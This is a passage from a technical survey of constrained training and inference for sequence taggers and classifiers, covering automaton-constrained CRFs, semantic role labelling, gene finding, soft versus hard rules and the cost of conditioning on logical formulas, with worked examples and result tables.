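In the other example, the legal sequences repeat either ac or bc throughout. With k repetitions, the correct output is (ac)ᵏ with probability 3/4 and (bc)ᵏ with probability 1/4. The c's again separate the labels that matter, so the ordinary CRF chooses a or b afresh each time, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. It gives the two legal sequences (3/4)ᵏ and (1/4)ᵏ, and conditioning on the rule gives (ac)ᵏ

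(3/4)ᵏ / ( (3/4)ᵏ + (1/4)ᵏ ) = 3ᵏ / (3ᵏ + 1)

With k = 1 this is the correct 0.75, but with k = 5 it is 0.996, because the model treats one piece of evidence as k independent pieces. Its expected loss is ln(3ᵏ + 1) − (3/4) k ln 3, which grows by about 0.27 with each repetition and reaches 2.75 at k = 10. With constrained training, the expected loss is 0.56 for every k, because the model learns to spread the evidence over the positions. At k = 10, it favours each a over b by a factor of only 3^(1/10), or about 1.12.

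The difference in loss can therefore be arbitrarily large, but both models always pick (ac)ᵏ and are right 75 percent of the time. Constrained training would matter here only to someone who uses the probabilities, for example to decide which outputs a person should check.

Both examples depend on the input leaving the labels uncertain. When a tagger can predict each label with near certainty, modelling how the labels depend on one another helps little, as Papay, Klinger and Padó (2024) observe in *Regular-pattern-sensitive CRFs for Distant Label Interactions*.

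### Role labelling with an automaton

Papay's group then tested constrained training on semantic role labelling, using the OntoNotes corpus and a CRF on top of RoBERTa, a pretrained language encoder. They kept the rules about repeated roles and references and added a third, that a continuation of a role must come after that role.

The corpus has 66 roles, counting continuations and references. An automaton for all of them needs more than 2² × 3¹⁹ (about 4.6 billion) states. To fit the automaton on their hardware, the researchers dropped the rule about references and removed rare roles from the training data. They kept five core roles, 17 other roles and references, and the continuation of A1. Their models could therefore find at most 99 percent of the correct arguments.

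The smaller automaton has 672 states. It needs 2⁵ = 32 states to track which of the five core roles have occurred, and the rest record which argument the tagger is inside. Its 2,592 edges become tags, whereas an ordinary B-I-O tagger for the same 23 roles has 47. The number of tag pairs to consider for each word therefore rises from 2,209 to 6.7 million. Merging edges with the same source and label would have left 1,312 tags and about a quarter of the pairs.

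The scores below are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRF, all roles | 86.82 | 87.73 | 87.27 | 24 h |
| Ordinary CRF, reduced roles | 87.33 | 85.95 | 86.63 | 23 h |
| Constrained decoding, reduced roles | 87.28 | 87.13 | 87.20 | 23 h |
| Constrained training, reduced roles | 87.22 | 87.79 | 87.51 | 88 h |

Constrained training had a significantly higher F1 than each of the other methods. With the reduced set of roles, constrained decoding scored 0.57 points higher than the ordinary CRF, and constrained training scored another 0.31 points higher. But constrained decoding did no better than an ordinary CRF that used all the roles, because dropping the rare roles lowered F1 about as much as the rules raised it.

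Violations were already rare, occurring in 0.81 percent of outputs from the CRF with all roles and 0.84 percent from the CRF with reduced roles. Constrained training could still help with the other 99 percent of outputs, as it did with bcd.

The result for constrained decoding is puzzling. It uses the same weights as the ordinary CRF with reduced roles, so it should change only the 0.84 percent of outputs that break a rule. Yet it found an additional 1.18 percent of all the correct arguments. To account for that, each changed output would have to gain about 1.4 times as many correct arguments as an average output contains. It is therefore uncertain how much of the benefit comes from decoding and how much from training, but this doesn't affect the comparison between constrained training and the CRF with all roles.

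Constrained training scored 0.24 points higher in that comparison, which is the one a user would care about. But training took almost four times as long, and labelling the test set took 18 minutes 55 seconds instead of 55 seconds. The researchers also had to discard six training examples that broke the rules.

### A second measurement, from gene finding

Gene finding is also sequence tagging. The program labels each base, or letter, of a DNA sequence as lying between genes, in an exon (a stretch that codes for protein) or in an intron (a stretch that the cell cuts out). A gene must begin with a start codon and end with a stop codon, and the bases of its exons form groups of three. An intron can interrupt a group, which then resumes in the next exon. About half of human genes have an intron of 10,000 bases or more, so a tagger may have to store its position in a group across that whole distance.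 An automaton needs only three intron states to do this, one for each position.

Most gene finders enforce such rules with a hidden Markov model, which is in effect an automaton with probabilities on its edges. *Helixer* applies one only after a neural network has labelled the bases. In *Tiberius*, Gabriel, Becker and colleagues (2024) put a 15-state hidden Markov model inside the network. They trained the network for six days without the model, then for nine days with it.

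Compared with using the hidden Markov model only at inference, the additional constrained training raised average F1 by 2.6 points to 55.1 percent for whole genes and by 1.1 points to 89.7 percent for exons. This looks like a larger benefit than in role labelling, but the version without constrained training didn't get the extra nine days, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The loss also differed from the one in the proof because it scored each base separately.

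Helixer averaged only 19.3 percent for whole genes, but most of its gap to Tiberius has other causes. When Gabriel and colleagues removed Tiberius's special loss function and separate labels for exon borders, its F1 for whole genes fell by 21.1 points.

### Adding automata only when an output breaks a rule

Papay's group had to fit every rule into one automaton before training began, which constrained decoding does not require. In *A General-Purpose Algorithm for Constrained Sequential Inference*, Deutsch, Upadhyay and Roth (2019) write a separate automaton for each rule and combine them only as needed. Their algorithm first labels the sentence without any rules. If the output breaks a rule, the algorithm adds that rule's automaton to the active set, which holds the rules in use, and labels the sentence again. It repeats this until the output breaks no rules.

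Running all the automata side by side would take less computation, but the search can get stuck. Suppose one rule allows only ab and cd, and another only ab and cf. Both allow c as the first label, but the first rule then requires d and the second f, so the search cannot continue, even though ab satisfies both rules. The combined automaton accepts only ab, so it does not allow c as the first label.

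Deutsch and colleagues constrained a semantic role labeller with seven automata. Five forbade repeated roles, one excluded roles that the verb doesn't take, and one required certain stretches of text to have a single label. The constraints raised F1 from 81.53 to 83.03. A constrained network trained on half the data did about as well as an unconstrained network trained on all of it.

Combining all seven automata gives 1,043 states. The active set needed 34 on average, because 80 percent of the outputs broke no rule and required no automaton. Labelling was 5.2 times as fast as with the full combination. The speed-up was smaller for networks trained on less data, which broke the rules more often.

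Deutsch and colleagues took the idea from Tromble and Eisner but changed the search. In their role-labelling tests, they chose labels greedily from left to right. The output is legal, but it may be far from the best legal one, as A C was in the two-step example. Tromble and Eisner used Viterbi, which finds the best sequence under the rules added so far. If that sequence also obeys the remaining rules, it is the best under all of them, so their answer is exact.

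Tromble and Eisner applied their method to the rules and local classifier of Roth and Yih. It ran on a slower computer but gave the same output as the integer program, in 0.009 seconds per case instead of 0.162. Although the classifier ignored neighbouring labels, 55 percent of its outputs broke no rule. Combining all the automata from the start took 0.522 seconds, which was slower than the integer program.

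Constrained training by likelihood can't use an active set, because computing P(K|x) requires every rule for every training example, even when the best output is already legal. An active set would probably have suited Papay's constrained decoding, since fewer than 1 percent of the outputs needed correction. It might also have let the researchers keep all 66 roles and the rule about references.

Constraining the tagger only in decoding also makes the rules easier to change. Deutsch and colleagues build new automata for each sentence, covering the verb's roles and the stretches of text. Papay and colleagues use a single automaton for all inputs and leave rules that depend on the input to future work.

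### Learning more than the legal sequences

Training through an automaton can also do things that decoding with one cannot. In Papay and colleagues' 2024 paper, the user lists label patterns that might matter but no longer needs to know which are forbidden. The CRF learns from data how much each pattern should raise or lower a sequence's score at each position. The earlier constrained CRF is the special case with one pattern, "any illegal sequence", and a fixed weight that rules it out. The new version can therefore represent a rule that usually holds but has exceptions.

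The group tested it on artificial data. In one task, the input shows how many of nine positions carry the label A but not which ones, so even a perfect model gets 14.64 percent of sequences entirely right. The new CRF reached 14.61 percent and an ordinary one 11.27. In another task, two labels far apart had to form a matching pair, and the model had to learn which pairs match. The best possible score was 16.67 percent; the new CRF reached 16.60 and an ordinary one 6.97. The automaton can still grow exponentially with the number of patterns, and the experiments don't include real text.

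Using an automaton in training can also let a network learn labels that are missing from the data by using the labels that are there. In *NeSyA*, Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024) trained a network to recognise from video whether two people were meeting, moving together or doing neither. The network predicts what each person is doing, such as walking or standing inactive, and a three-state automaton turns these activities into events. The training loss used only the event labels, but the network could learn the activities from them because every step of the automaton is differentiable. Adding the automaton only at inference would first require a network trained on labelled activities.

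With its best settings, the system reached an F1 of 0.85 on new video, compared with 0.78 for a transformer with ten times as many parameters and 0.56 for an LSTM. These figures are rough, because the dataset had only eight training and three test sequences, and results varied widely between runs. The researchers also generated the event labels with the same automaton, so the rules fitted the data perfectly.

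### The same construction in language models

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction with language models, but only for inference. It turns an automaton into a hidden Markov model whose hidden states are the automaton's edges, then multiplies this model by a second hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. Like the auxiliary model of Özgü and colleagues, the product estimates how probable a legal ending is after each possible token.

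Diffusion language models are closer to taggers. They start with every position blank and fill in several at a time. Like the simplest neural tagger, they use a separate probability distribution for each position, so their choices can be illegal in combination. For example, if the text must be a number, "1." and ".1" are both legal, but choosing each character independently can produce "..".

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, condition these distributions exactly on an automaton at every step. They also shorten the computation by first choosing the automaton's state at the middle of the text. The two halves are then independent, so a computer can work on them in parallel and split each again, and a text of 256 tokens needs about 8 successive rounds instead of 256. Gabriel and colleagues similarly made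 their Viterbi algorithm more than 17 times as fast by cutting the DNA into segments and solving each for every possible state at its borders.

On a function-calling test, Dang and Ermon's method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when the model chose the most probable output, and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent when it sampled at random. The method added less than 5 percent to the running time. The conditioning is exact only within each step, because later steps change the distributions. Computing the exact result for the whole process is still intractable.

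## When the rule is sometimes wrong: an analysis of prediction error

Papay's group assumed in their proof that no correct sequence ever breaks the rule. Wang and colleagues dropped that assumption. They compared a constraint penalty with constrained inference and worked out when each lowers a model's prediction error, including when the rule is noisy. To keep the mathematics manageable, they studied classifiers that choose one label for each input rather than taggers.

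Their results depend on three averages over all inputs:

- The risk R(f) is the average probability that the model f gives to wrong labels. Its logarithmic version, the cross-entropy risk, is the average of −ln of the correct label's probability.
- The violation V(f) is the average probability that f gives to labels the rule forbids.
- The noise rate V₀ is the share of inputs whose correct label the rule forbids.

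V is calculated from the model's probabilities, so a model that always gives forbidden labels a probability of 0.1 has a V of 0.10, even if its top choice never breaks the rule. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate V, but estimating V₀ requires correct labels. V₀ is about 0.02 for the "candidate" rule in role labelling, based on Tromble and Eisner's count of exceptions.

### A penalty narrows the choice of models

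Suppose training can choose among three models. For simplicity, each gives the same probabilities for every input, and the rule has no exceptions.

| Model | Correct label | Wrong but legal label | Forbidden label | Correct label under a hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| M2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| M3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Ordinary training picks M1, which has the lowest risk, 0.40. Training with a penalty minimises R(f) + ρV(f), where ρ is the weight of the penalty. This total is 0.40 + 0.20ρ for M1 and 0.45 for M2. With any ρ above 0.25, the penalty biases training into picking M2, the less accurate model, even though the rule is always right.

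Wang and colleagues prove that the extra risk is at most ρ(V(f₀) − V(f∞)), where f₀ is the model with the lowest risk and f∞ is the model with the lowest violation. At ρ = 0.25 this limit is 0.05, which equals the difference between M1 and M2. There is no bias if the most accurate model also violates the rule least. This condition nearly holds when the neural network is flexible and the rule has few exceptions.

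In return, the penalty shrinks the set of models that training could produce. If some available model has a violation of at most u, the trained model's violation is at most u + 1/ρ. This is because the trained model's total includes ρV and can't exceed the total of f∞, which is at most 1 + ρu. With ρ = 20 and u close to zero, the trained model's violation is at most about 0.05.

A smaller set helps because a model can do well on the training sample by luck, and luck has fewer chances when there are fewer models. The analysis measures the size of the set by its Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the models' scores can match random plus and minus signs. In simplified form, the bound on the trained model's risk is

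R(f₀) + ρ(V(f₀) − V(f∞)) + complexity of the models with V ≤ u + 1/ρ + sampling error

Raising ρ increases the second term and reduces the third. This trade-off is most favourable when there are many unlabelled inputs, because these show which models have low violation.

The reduction in complexity can be small. According to Wang and colleagues' formula for a linear classifier, a rule that removes one of five labels lowers the limit on complexity by at most about 5 percent.

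A noisy rule adds to the bias. A model that is right about every input, including the exceptions, has zero risk and a violation of V₀, so its total is ρV₀. A model that follows the rule everywhere, and so gets only the exceptions wrong, has a total of V₀, which is lower whenever ρ is above 1. The limit of u + 1/ρ also excludes models only when ρ is above 1, because no violation can exceed 1. Any weight large enough to guarantee a smaller set would therefore also make a fully flexible model get the exceptions wrong.

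The change is gradual with the logarithmic losses used in practice, such as the semantic loss. On an exception, a fully flexible model would give the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.91 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.5 for ρ = 1.

### When correcting the output helps

Constrained inference subtracts μ from the score of every forbidden label. Suppose the model gives forbidden labels a total probability of v for some input. If the correct label is legal, subtracting μ and rescaling lowers its log loss by −ln(1 − v(1 − e^(−μ))). If the rule forbids the correct label, the change is the same amount minus μ. The average reduction in cross-entropy risk is therefore

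E[ −ln(1 − v(1 − e^(−μ))) ] − μV₀ ≥ V(1 − e^(−μ)) − μV₀

The inequality holds because −ln(1 − z) is never less than z. The right-hand side is the lower bound that Wang and colleagues give.

They also prove that some positive μ lowers the cross-entropy risk if and only if V is greater than V₀. As μ rises, the reduction in risk changes at a rate equal to the corrected model's violation minus V₀. This rate is V − V₀ at μ = 0 and falls as μ increases, because a larger μ takes more probability away from forbidden labels. If V − V₀ is zero or negative, no positive μ lowers the risk. If it is positive, the risk is lowest when the corrected model's violation equals V₀, which means the model breaks the rule as often as the correct labels do.

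Take a model with V = 0.10 and a rule with V₀ = 0.02:

| μ | Guaranteed reduction in cross-entropy risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.043 |
| ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.035 |
| 4.97 | 0 |
| 6 | none (the bound is −0.020) |

The bound peaks where 0.10 × e^(−μ) = 0.02, which gives μ = ln 5. The range of safe values of μ depends on the ratio of V to V₀. If V were 0.04, twice the noise rate, the guarantee would hold only for μ below 1.59 instead of 4.97.

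The true reduction can be much larger than the bound, depending on how the violation is spread over inputs. If the model gives forbidden labels a probability of 0.1 on every input, the best μ is 1.69 and the reduction is 0.051, close to the bound. If it instead gives them 0.9 on one input in nine and 0 on the rest, and all the exceptions are among the inputs with 0.9, V is still 0.10, but the best μ is 3.71 and the reduction is 0.160.

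A hard rule (infinite μ) gives zero probability to the correct label on the 2 percent of inputs where the rule is wrong, which makes the cross-entropy risk infinite. These exceptions can raise the ordinary risk R by at most 0.02, because each adds at most 1 to the total before averaging, and the gains on the other 98 percent of inputs may outweigh that. A hard rule with a few exceptions can therefore still improve the labels, but its probabilities are useless for judging when the rule might be wrong.

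### Training through the rule favours models that break it

Papay's group proved that correction with a hard rule that has no exceptions lowers the cross-entropy risk by the model's average semantic loss. Training with the correction in place therefore minimises the risk *minus* the semantic loss, whereas training with a penalty minimises the risk *plus* ρ times the semantic loss. The two methods push the model's rule violations in opposite directions.

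Wang and colleagues note that constraining the best unconstrained model does not give the best constrained model, and the table of three models shows an example. Training through a hard rule picks M3, which would always choose the forbidden label if used alone. But the rule removes that label, and M3 gives very little probability to the remaining wrong label. Its loss under the rule is 0.12, compared with 0.29 for M1 and 0.60 for M2. Ordinary training picks M1, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 once the rule is applied, compared with 0.89 for M3.

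This agrees with the ordering of log losses that Papay's group proved, but M3 may still be hard to find from a small sample. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of forbidden labels leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so constrained inference lacks the penalty's protection against overfitting. Punyakanok and colleagues had already found that this form of training may need many examples.

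### Correcting a model that a penalty has trained

Combining the methods in sequence can go wrong, as M2 shows. The penalty has already removed all of M2's violations, so a hard rule doesn't change its probabilities. M1 was only slightly more accurate than M2 before correction, but correction raises its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75.

Correcting a penalised model can make it worse when the rule is noisy. A penalty with weight ρ keeps the model's violation at or below V(f∞) + 1/ρ. If this bound is at most V₀, the model breaks the rule no more often than the correct labels do, and no μ can lower its cross-entropy risk. For example, if V₀ is 0.02 and V(f∞) is zero, this is guaranteed for any ρ of 50 or more. It may also happen at much lower weights, because the bound is loose. A practitioner can instead compare the trained model's measured violation with V₀.

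A combination can still work if the correction is also applied during training. Wang and colleagues show that if the correction improves the ordinary model, a small enough penalty keeps the cross-entropy risk below that of the best uncorrected model. A noisier rule requires a smaller penalty. If the rule has no exceptions and μ is very large, almost any ρ is safe, but the penalty has little effect because every corrected model already follows the rule.

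Models trained with a penalty often still violate the rules enough for correction at inference time to help. *Structured Tuning for Semantic Role Labeling* (2020) reports that role labellers trained with penalties on 3 percent of a corpus broke the rules less often than unpenalised ones but still made many invalid predictions. Even with plentiful data, the penalty barely reduced violations of a rule that depends on outside knowledge, and the paper concludes that such rules make constrained inference necessary. Lee and colleagues applied their weight adjustment to a role labeller already trained with a similar penalty. The adjustment still improved its output significantly, although A* search did not. In the experiment by Nandwani's group on entities and parts of speech, however, correction brought no further improvement after training with the penalty.

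### From single labels to whole sequences

Wang and colleagues leave sequences to future work, but part of their analysis applies directly if we treat each complete sequence as a single label. The formula for the reduction in risk uses only the total probability of forbidden outputs, so it holds however many outputs there are. V is then the average probability that a tagger gives to rule-breaking sequences, and V₀ is the share of inputs whose correct sequence breaks the rule somewhere.

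Longer sequences are more likely to contain an exception to a rule. If the correct labels break a rule at one position in a thousand, independently, then about 2 percent of 20-element sequences contain at least one exception. A hard rule would give each of those correct sequences a probability of zero, even if the other 19 labels follow the rule.

The results on penalties need more work because they use a complexity measure designed for single-label classifiers. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing it with one designed for structured outputs, but they do not derive the resulting bounds. They also warn that the strong dependence between labels that makes rules useful may make it harder to generalise from a sample.

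### Soft rules for citations and advertisements

The analysis of inference covers a family of models that Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012) had already tested on sequences in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*. A constrained conditional model subtracts a penalty μₖ from an ordinary model's score for each position where the output breaks rule k. Breaking a rule at two positions therefore doubles the penalty, whereas Wang's version subtracts μ once from the score of any forbidden output.

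Chang and colleagues set the penalties by counting. If the correct labels in the training data break rule k at a share qₖ of positions, then

μₖ = ln( (1 − qₖ) / qₖ )

A rule with no exceptions in the data gets an infinite penalty, and a rule with exceptions at 2 percent of positions gets a penalty of 3.89. Training requires no inference, and the base model trains as if there were no rules.

This formula ignores the probability v that the base model already gives to forbidden labels. For a single decision with constant v, the best penalty is ln((1 − V₀)/V₀) − ln((1 − v)/v). The second term is zero only if v is 0.5. With v = 0.1 and V₀ = 0.02, the counting formula gives 3.89, but the best value is 3.89 − 2.20 = 1.69. In the earlier example, a penalty of 3.89 guarantees a reduction of only 0.020 instead of 0.048.

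Counting is also unreliable on small samples. If the true noise rate is 0.02, the chance of seeing no exceptions in 100 labelled examples is 13 percent, and a noisy rule would then be treated as a hard one.

The group tested the method on two tagging tasks, with a hidden Markov model as the base model. The tasks were to label the words of bibliographic references with 13 fields, such as author and title, and those of apartment advertisements with 12. The rules required, for example, that a new field start only after punctuation and that each field appear only once in a reference, but some correct labellings broke the rules.

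With 300 labelled references, the soft rules raised the share of correctly labelled words from 86.69 to 93.92 percent. More training data would not have made the rules unnecessary. When the researchers added the test references to the training set, the base model reached only 95.63 percent on them, and the rules raised this to 99.22 percent. The model links only neighbouring labels, so it cannot represent some of the rules and breaks them often no matter how many examples it is trained on.

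The group also compared soft rules with hard ones. In this comparison, the system applied the rules to 1,000 unlabelled texts as well and retrained on the results. The table shows the percentage of words labelled correctly.

| Labelled examples | References, soft | References, hard | Advertisements, soft | Advertisements, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.65 | 78.18 | 70.79 | 69.91 |
| 10 | 81.51 | 81.11 | 75.40 | 73.46 |
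| 20 | 85.11 | 85.16 | 77.56 | 75.25 |
| 300 (references) or 100 (advertisements) | 94.32 | 92.80 | 82.00 | 79.59 |

Soft rules had little or no advantage over hard rules with five examples but a clear one with the largest training sets. One possible explanation, based on Wang's analysis, is that more examples reduce how much the model violates the rule while the noise rate stays the same, so the best penalty becomes smaller and a hard rule overshoots it by more. But larger samples also give better estimates of the penalties, and hard rules may have introduced errors into some of the labels used for retraining. The experiment can't separate these effects.

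Soft rules also improved a stronger base model. *Learning Soft Linear Constraints with Application to Citation Field Extraction* (2014) adds them to a CRF and reports 17.9 percent fewer errors than a plain CRF on a more varied set of references. The rules of Chang and colleagues helped there too, and adding rules derived from data helped further.

Allowing a rule to be broken matters most when exceptions are frequent or the search is strict. When Lee and colleagues tested role labelling with noisy constraints, A* search did significantly worse than the network without constraints, while the more lenient weight adjustment did better.

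### Rules that someone wrote down wrongly

A rule may have exceptions because the pattern it describes has them, or because its author made a mistake. The analysis implies that making the rule too strict by mistake raises V₀, because the rule then forbids some correct labels. If the mistake instead makes the rule too permissive, V₀ stays at zero because the rule forbids no correct labels, and the only drawback is that it catches fewer errors.

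*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tests rules that language models wrote, sometimes incorrectly, from plain-English descriptions. Its tasks involve sets of yes/no labels rather than sequences, and a hard layer applied each rule during both training and inference. On one logic task, the correct formula gave an F1 of 0.81. A formula that allowed only 2 percent of the legal combinations gave 0.70, and two others that allowed equally few combinations gave about 0.54 and 0.45. On a route-finding task, formulas that allowed 1.75 times the correct number of combinations lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers suggest that the network learns from its training labels to avoid illegal combinations that the rule fails to exclude. It cannot learn to output correct combinations that a hard rule forbids.

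The researchers also used the rules only as a penalty. The formula that had lowered F1 by 0.11 in the hard layer lowered it from 0.79 to 0.74 as a penalty, and the share of outputs that satisfied the true rule fell from 66 to 43 percent. This 0.05 drop in F1 is not comparable to the 0.11 drop, because the baseline for the penalty was a network with no rule. The effect of permissive rules was less clear with the penalty. Of the two formulas that allowed 1.75 times too many combinations, one raised F1 by 0.07 and the other lowered it by 0.16, but results on this task varied considerably between runs.

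The language models' formulas tended to be too permissive rather than too strict. Across the benchmarks, their recall (the share of legal combinations that a formula allows) was generally higher than their precision (the share of allowed combinations that are legal).

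## Conditioning a classifier on a logical formula: the cost of counting and of searching

A logical formula over yes/no labels can express any rule about a fixed number of outputs. A sequence tagger fits this form if each combination of position and label has its own yes/no variable and a rule requires exactly one label per position. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) compares three ways of using such a formula with an image classifier: adding a semantic loss in training, conditioning on the formula in both training and inference, and conditioning at inference only.

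### The losses and the prediction rules

The classifier gives each label i a score aᵢ, which it converts to a probability pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ)). It treats the labels as independent given the input, so the probability of a complete output is the product of pᵢ for every label set to 1 and 1 − pᵢ for every label set to 0. The ordinary loss L is −log P(y|x) for the correct output y, and the semantic loss S is −log P(K|x) for the formula K. Conditioning on K divides P(y|x) by P(K|x), so the loss becomes L − S.

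| Method | Training loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No formula | L | Most probable output |
| Semantic loss | L + λS | Most probable output |
| Conditioning throughout | L − S | Most probable valid output |
| Conditioning at inference | L | Most probable valid output |

Suppose the labels are reptile, crocodile and lizard, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.3. The formula requires every crocodile and every lizard to be a reptile, and nothing can be both a crocodile and a lizard. Without the formula, the classifier predicts crocodile without reptile, which has a probability of 0.231. The valid outputs are no label (0.154), reptile alone (0.126), reptile and crocodile (0.189), and reptile and lizard (0.054), for a total of 0.523. Both conditioned methods predict reptile and crocodile, the most probable of these. If that output is correct, its negative log-probability L is 1.67, and the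 semantic loss S, the negative log of the total, is 0.65. Adding the semantic loss with λ = 1 raises the training loss to 2.31, while conditioning lowers it to 1.02.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) derives the semantic loss from a set of axioms and proves that only this loss and its multiples satisfy them. Two formulas with the same meaning therefore always have the same loss. Soft logic lacks this property. The version that Nandwani and colleagues used adds the values on the two sides of an "or", so if "P" has a value of 0.4, "P or P" has a value of 0.8. The semantic loss of both formulas is −log 0.4.

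If the formula requires exactly one label to be true, conditioning gives label j a probability of e^(aⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(aᵢ) over all labels. This is the softmax, the standard output layer for choosing one label, so an ordinary tagger already conditions on this rule at every position, during both training and inference.

### A guarantee for fully correct predictions

Ledaguenel's group proved that conditioning at inference never turns a fully correct prediction into a wrong one, provided that the correct labels satisfy the formula. Suppose the classifier predicts y without the formula and y is correct. Then y is at least as probable as every other output. Conditioning keeps y, because y satisfies the formula, and divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, P(K|x), so y remains the most probable. If another valid output ties with y, the classifier must break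 the tie in the same way with and without the formula.

The proof fails if the correct labels break the formula. Suppose the picture above shows a crocodile and the annotators did not label crocodiles as reptiles. The classifier predicts crocodile alone, which matches their labels, but conditioning adds reptile, so the prediction no longer matches.

The guarantee also applies only to complete outputs, and a partly correct prediction can get worse. Suppose a classifier sees a picture of a floating log and gives the labels crocodile, reptile and animal probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, although none of them is correct. Without rules, it predicts crocodile alone and gets one label wrong. If crocodiles must be reptiles and reptiles must be animals, the most probable valid output is all three labels, at 0.108 compared with 0.042 for none, so conditioning gets all three wrong.

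Any procedure that leaves valid outputs unchanged, including repair to the nearest valid output, has the same guarantee, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer conditioning to a simpler repair. It also compares only predictions from the same weights, so it does not establish whether conditioning during training would do better.

### Why a sum can cost more than a search

The two training methods must compute the sum P(K|x) for every training example in every pass over the data. Conditioning at inference only has to find the best valid output, and dividing by P(K|x) does not change which valid output is best.

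Both problems are intractable for arbitrary formulas but tractable for formulas whose graph has a low treewidth. This graph has a point for each label and joins two labels if they appear in the same clause of the formula. Its treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree has a treewidth of 1, and a graph with densely linked labels has a high treewidth. For k labels and a treewidth of τ, the work for either problem grows roughly as k × 2^τ. With 271 labels and a treewidth of 10, k × 2^τ is about 278,000, whereas there are 2²⁷¹ possible outputs.

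Rules about neighbouring labels are easy to handle, since the forward algorithm adds up the scores of all valid sequences with about as much computation as Viterbi needs to find the best one. Ledaguenel's computational argument for leaving the formula out of training therefore hardly applies to the B-I-O rules, though it does apply to rules that link labels in more complicated patterns.

Most rules in this literature do not have bounded treewidth. In *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024), the same three researchers worked out which are still tractable. In the table, "easy" means that the time grows polynomially with the number of labels, and "hard" means that no polynomial algorithm exists unless some widely believed conjectures are false.

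| Rule | Finding the best valid output | Summing all valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy that forms a tree | Easy | Easy |
| Class hierarchy with multiple parents | Easy | Hard |
| Hierarchy with arbitrary exclusions | Hard | Hard |
| Limit on the number of true labels | Easy | Easy |
| Path through a graph without cycles | Easy | Easy |
| Path through a graph with cycles | Hard | Hard |
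| Matching | Easy | Hard |

A matching pairs items, such as people with tasks, so that no item belongs to two pairs. Twenty people and twenty tasks allow 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, complete pairings. Edmonds' algorithm finds the best matching without listing them all, but nobody knows an efficient way to add up their probabilities exactly. For hierarchies with multiple parents, finding the best output amounts to finding the lowest-weight cut that splits a network in two, which also has fast algorithms. In these two rows of the table, conditioning at inference scales to large problems, unlike the two training methods.

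In practice, software often loses this advantage. It usually compiles the formula once into a circuit of AND and OR gates and reuses the circuit for every example. If the inputs to each AND gate share no labels, the circuit finds the best valid output by multiplying at AND gates and taking the larger value at OR gates, even when an output satisfies two branches of the same OR gate. Replacing the maximum with addition gives the sum only if no output satisfies two branches in this way. Otherwise the circuit counts that output twice, just as the constrained CRF of Papay and colleagues would count a sequence with two paths twice.

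Circuits that meet the extra condition can be much larger. Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that most compilers impose it anyway, so someone who compiles a formula only for inference may still get the larger circuit needed for counting. They also prove that some matching rules have no small circuit of either kind, even though Edmonds' algorithm handles them easily. A solver that searches directly can be faster in other cases too, because it can use the particular probabilities to skip parts of the search.

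### Digits, animals and the WordNet hierarchy

Ledaguenel and colleagues compared the three methods and a classifier without the formula on three image tasks. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the formula required exactly one of ten labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses, and the network predicted all 120 labels. For ImageNet, they sampled 100 classes and added their parents from WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, which gave 271 labels after pruning. They trained networks of several sizes for up to 100 passes over the training data and counted a prediction as correct only if every label was right.

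Both methods with conditioned inference were significantly more accurate than the other two on all three tasks and at every network size. The advantage shrank as the networks grew but levelled off above zero. The method that conditions throughout trained faster than the one that conditions only at inference. This gap was largest in the first passes over the data and much smaller afterwards, and it was also smaller for larger networks. The 2023 workshop version, *Semantic Conditioning at Inference*, also reports that conditioning at inference makes better use of parameters and data.

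The gain on MNIST matters least. Without the formula, the classifier makes ten separate yes/no decisions, so it fails whenever it accepts two digits or none. Hardly anyone would build a digit classifier this way, because a softmax rules out such errors. Here, conditioning during both training and inference gives the ordinary softmax classifier, while the new method, which conditions only at inference, trains ten separate classifiers and picks the digit with the top score.

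These tasks also don't test the difference in computation between counting and searching. On CIFAR-100, a valid output has no label, a superclass alone, or a class with its superclass, which gives 1 + 20 + 100 = 121 valid outputs. A computer can add up their probabilities almost instantly. Ledaguenel's group reports no significant overhead from the sums or the searches in any experiment.

The experiments by Ledaguenel's group also don't test the semantic loss where it is most useful, because every training image had all its labels. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the semantic loss raised MNIST accuracy from 78.46 to 98.38 percent when only 100 images had labels and the network used the rest unlabelled. With all the labels, it raised accuracy only from 99.34 to 99.36 percent. The results of Ledaguenel's group show that a semantic loss is a poor substitute for conditioned inference when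 the data is fully labelled, but they don't show what it could add to conditioned inference when labels are scarce.

### Changing the formula after training

Ledaguenel's group argues that training with the ordinary loss gives independent representations of the labels, so the formula can be changed later. They add that changing it is impossible when training has entangled the labels through the formula. A small example supports part of this argument.

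Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish crocodiles from floating logs, and 70 percent of the pictures it confuses show a crocodile. Ordinary training gives crocodile and reptile a probability of 0.7 each, the correct probability for each label. Conditioning on the rule that crocodiles are reptiles then gives 0.62 to both labels together, 0.27 to reptile alone and 0.11 to neither. The correct figures are 0.7, 0 and 0.3. The error arises because the classifier treats the two labels as independent, although both depend on the same evidence.

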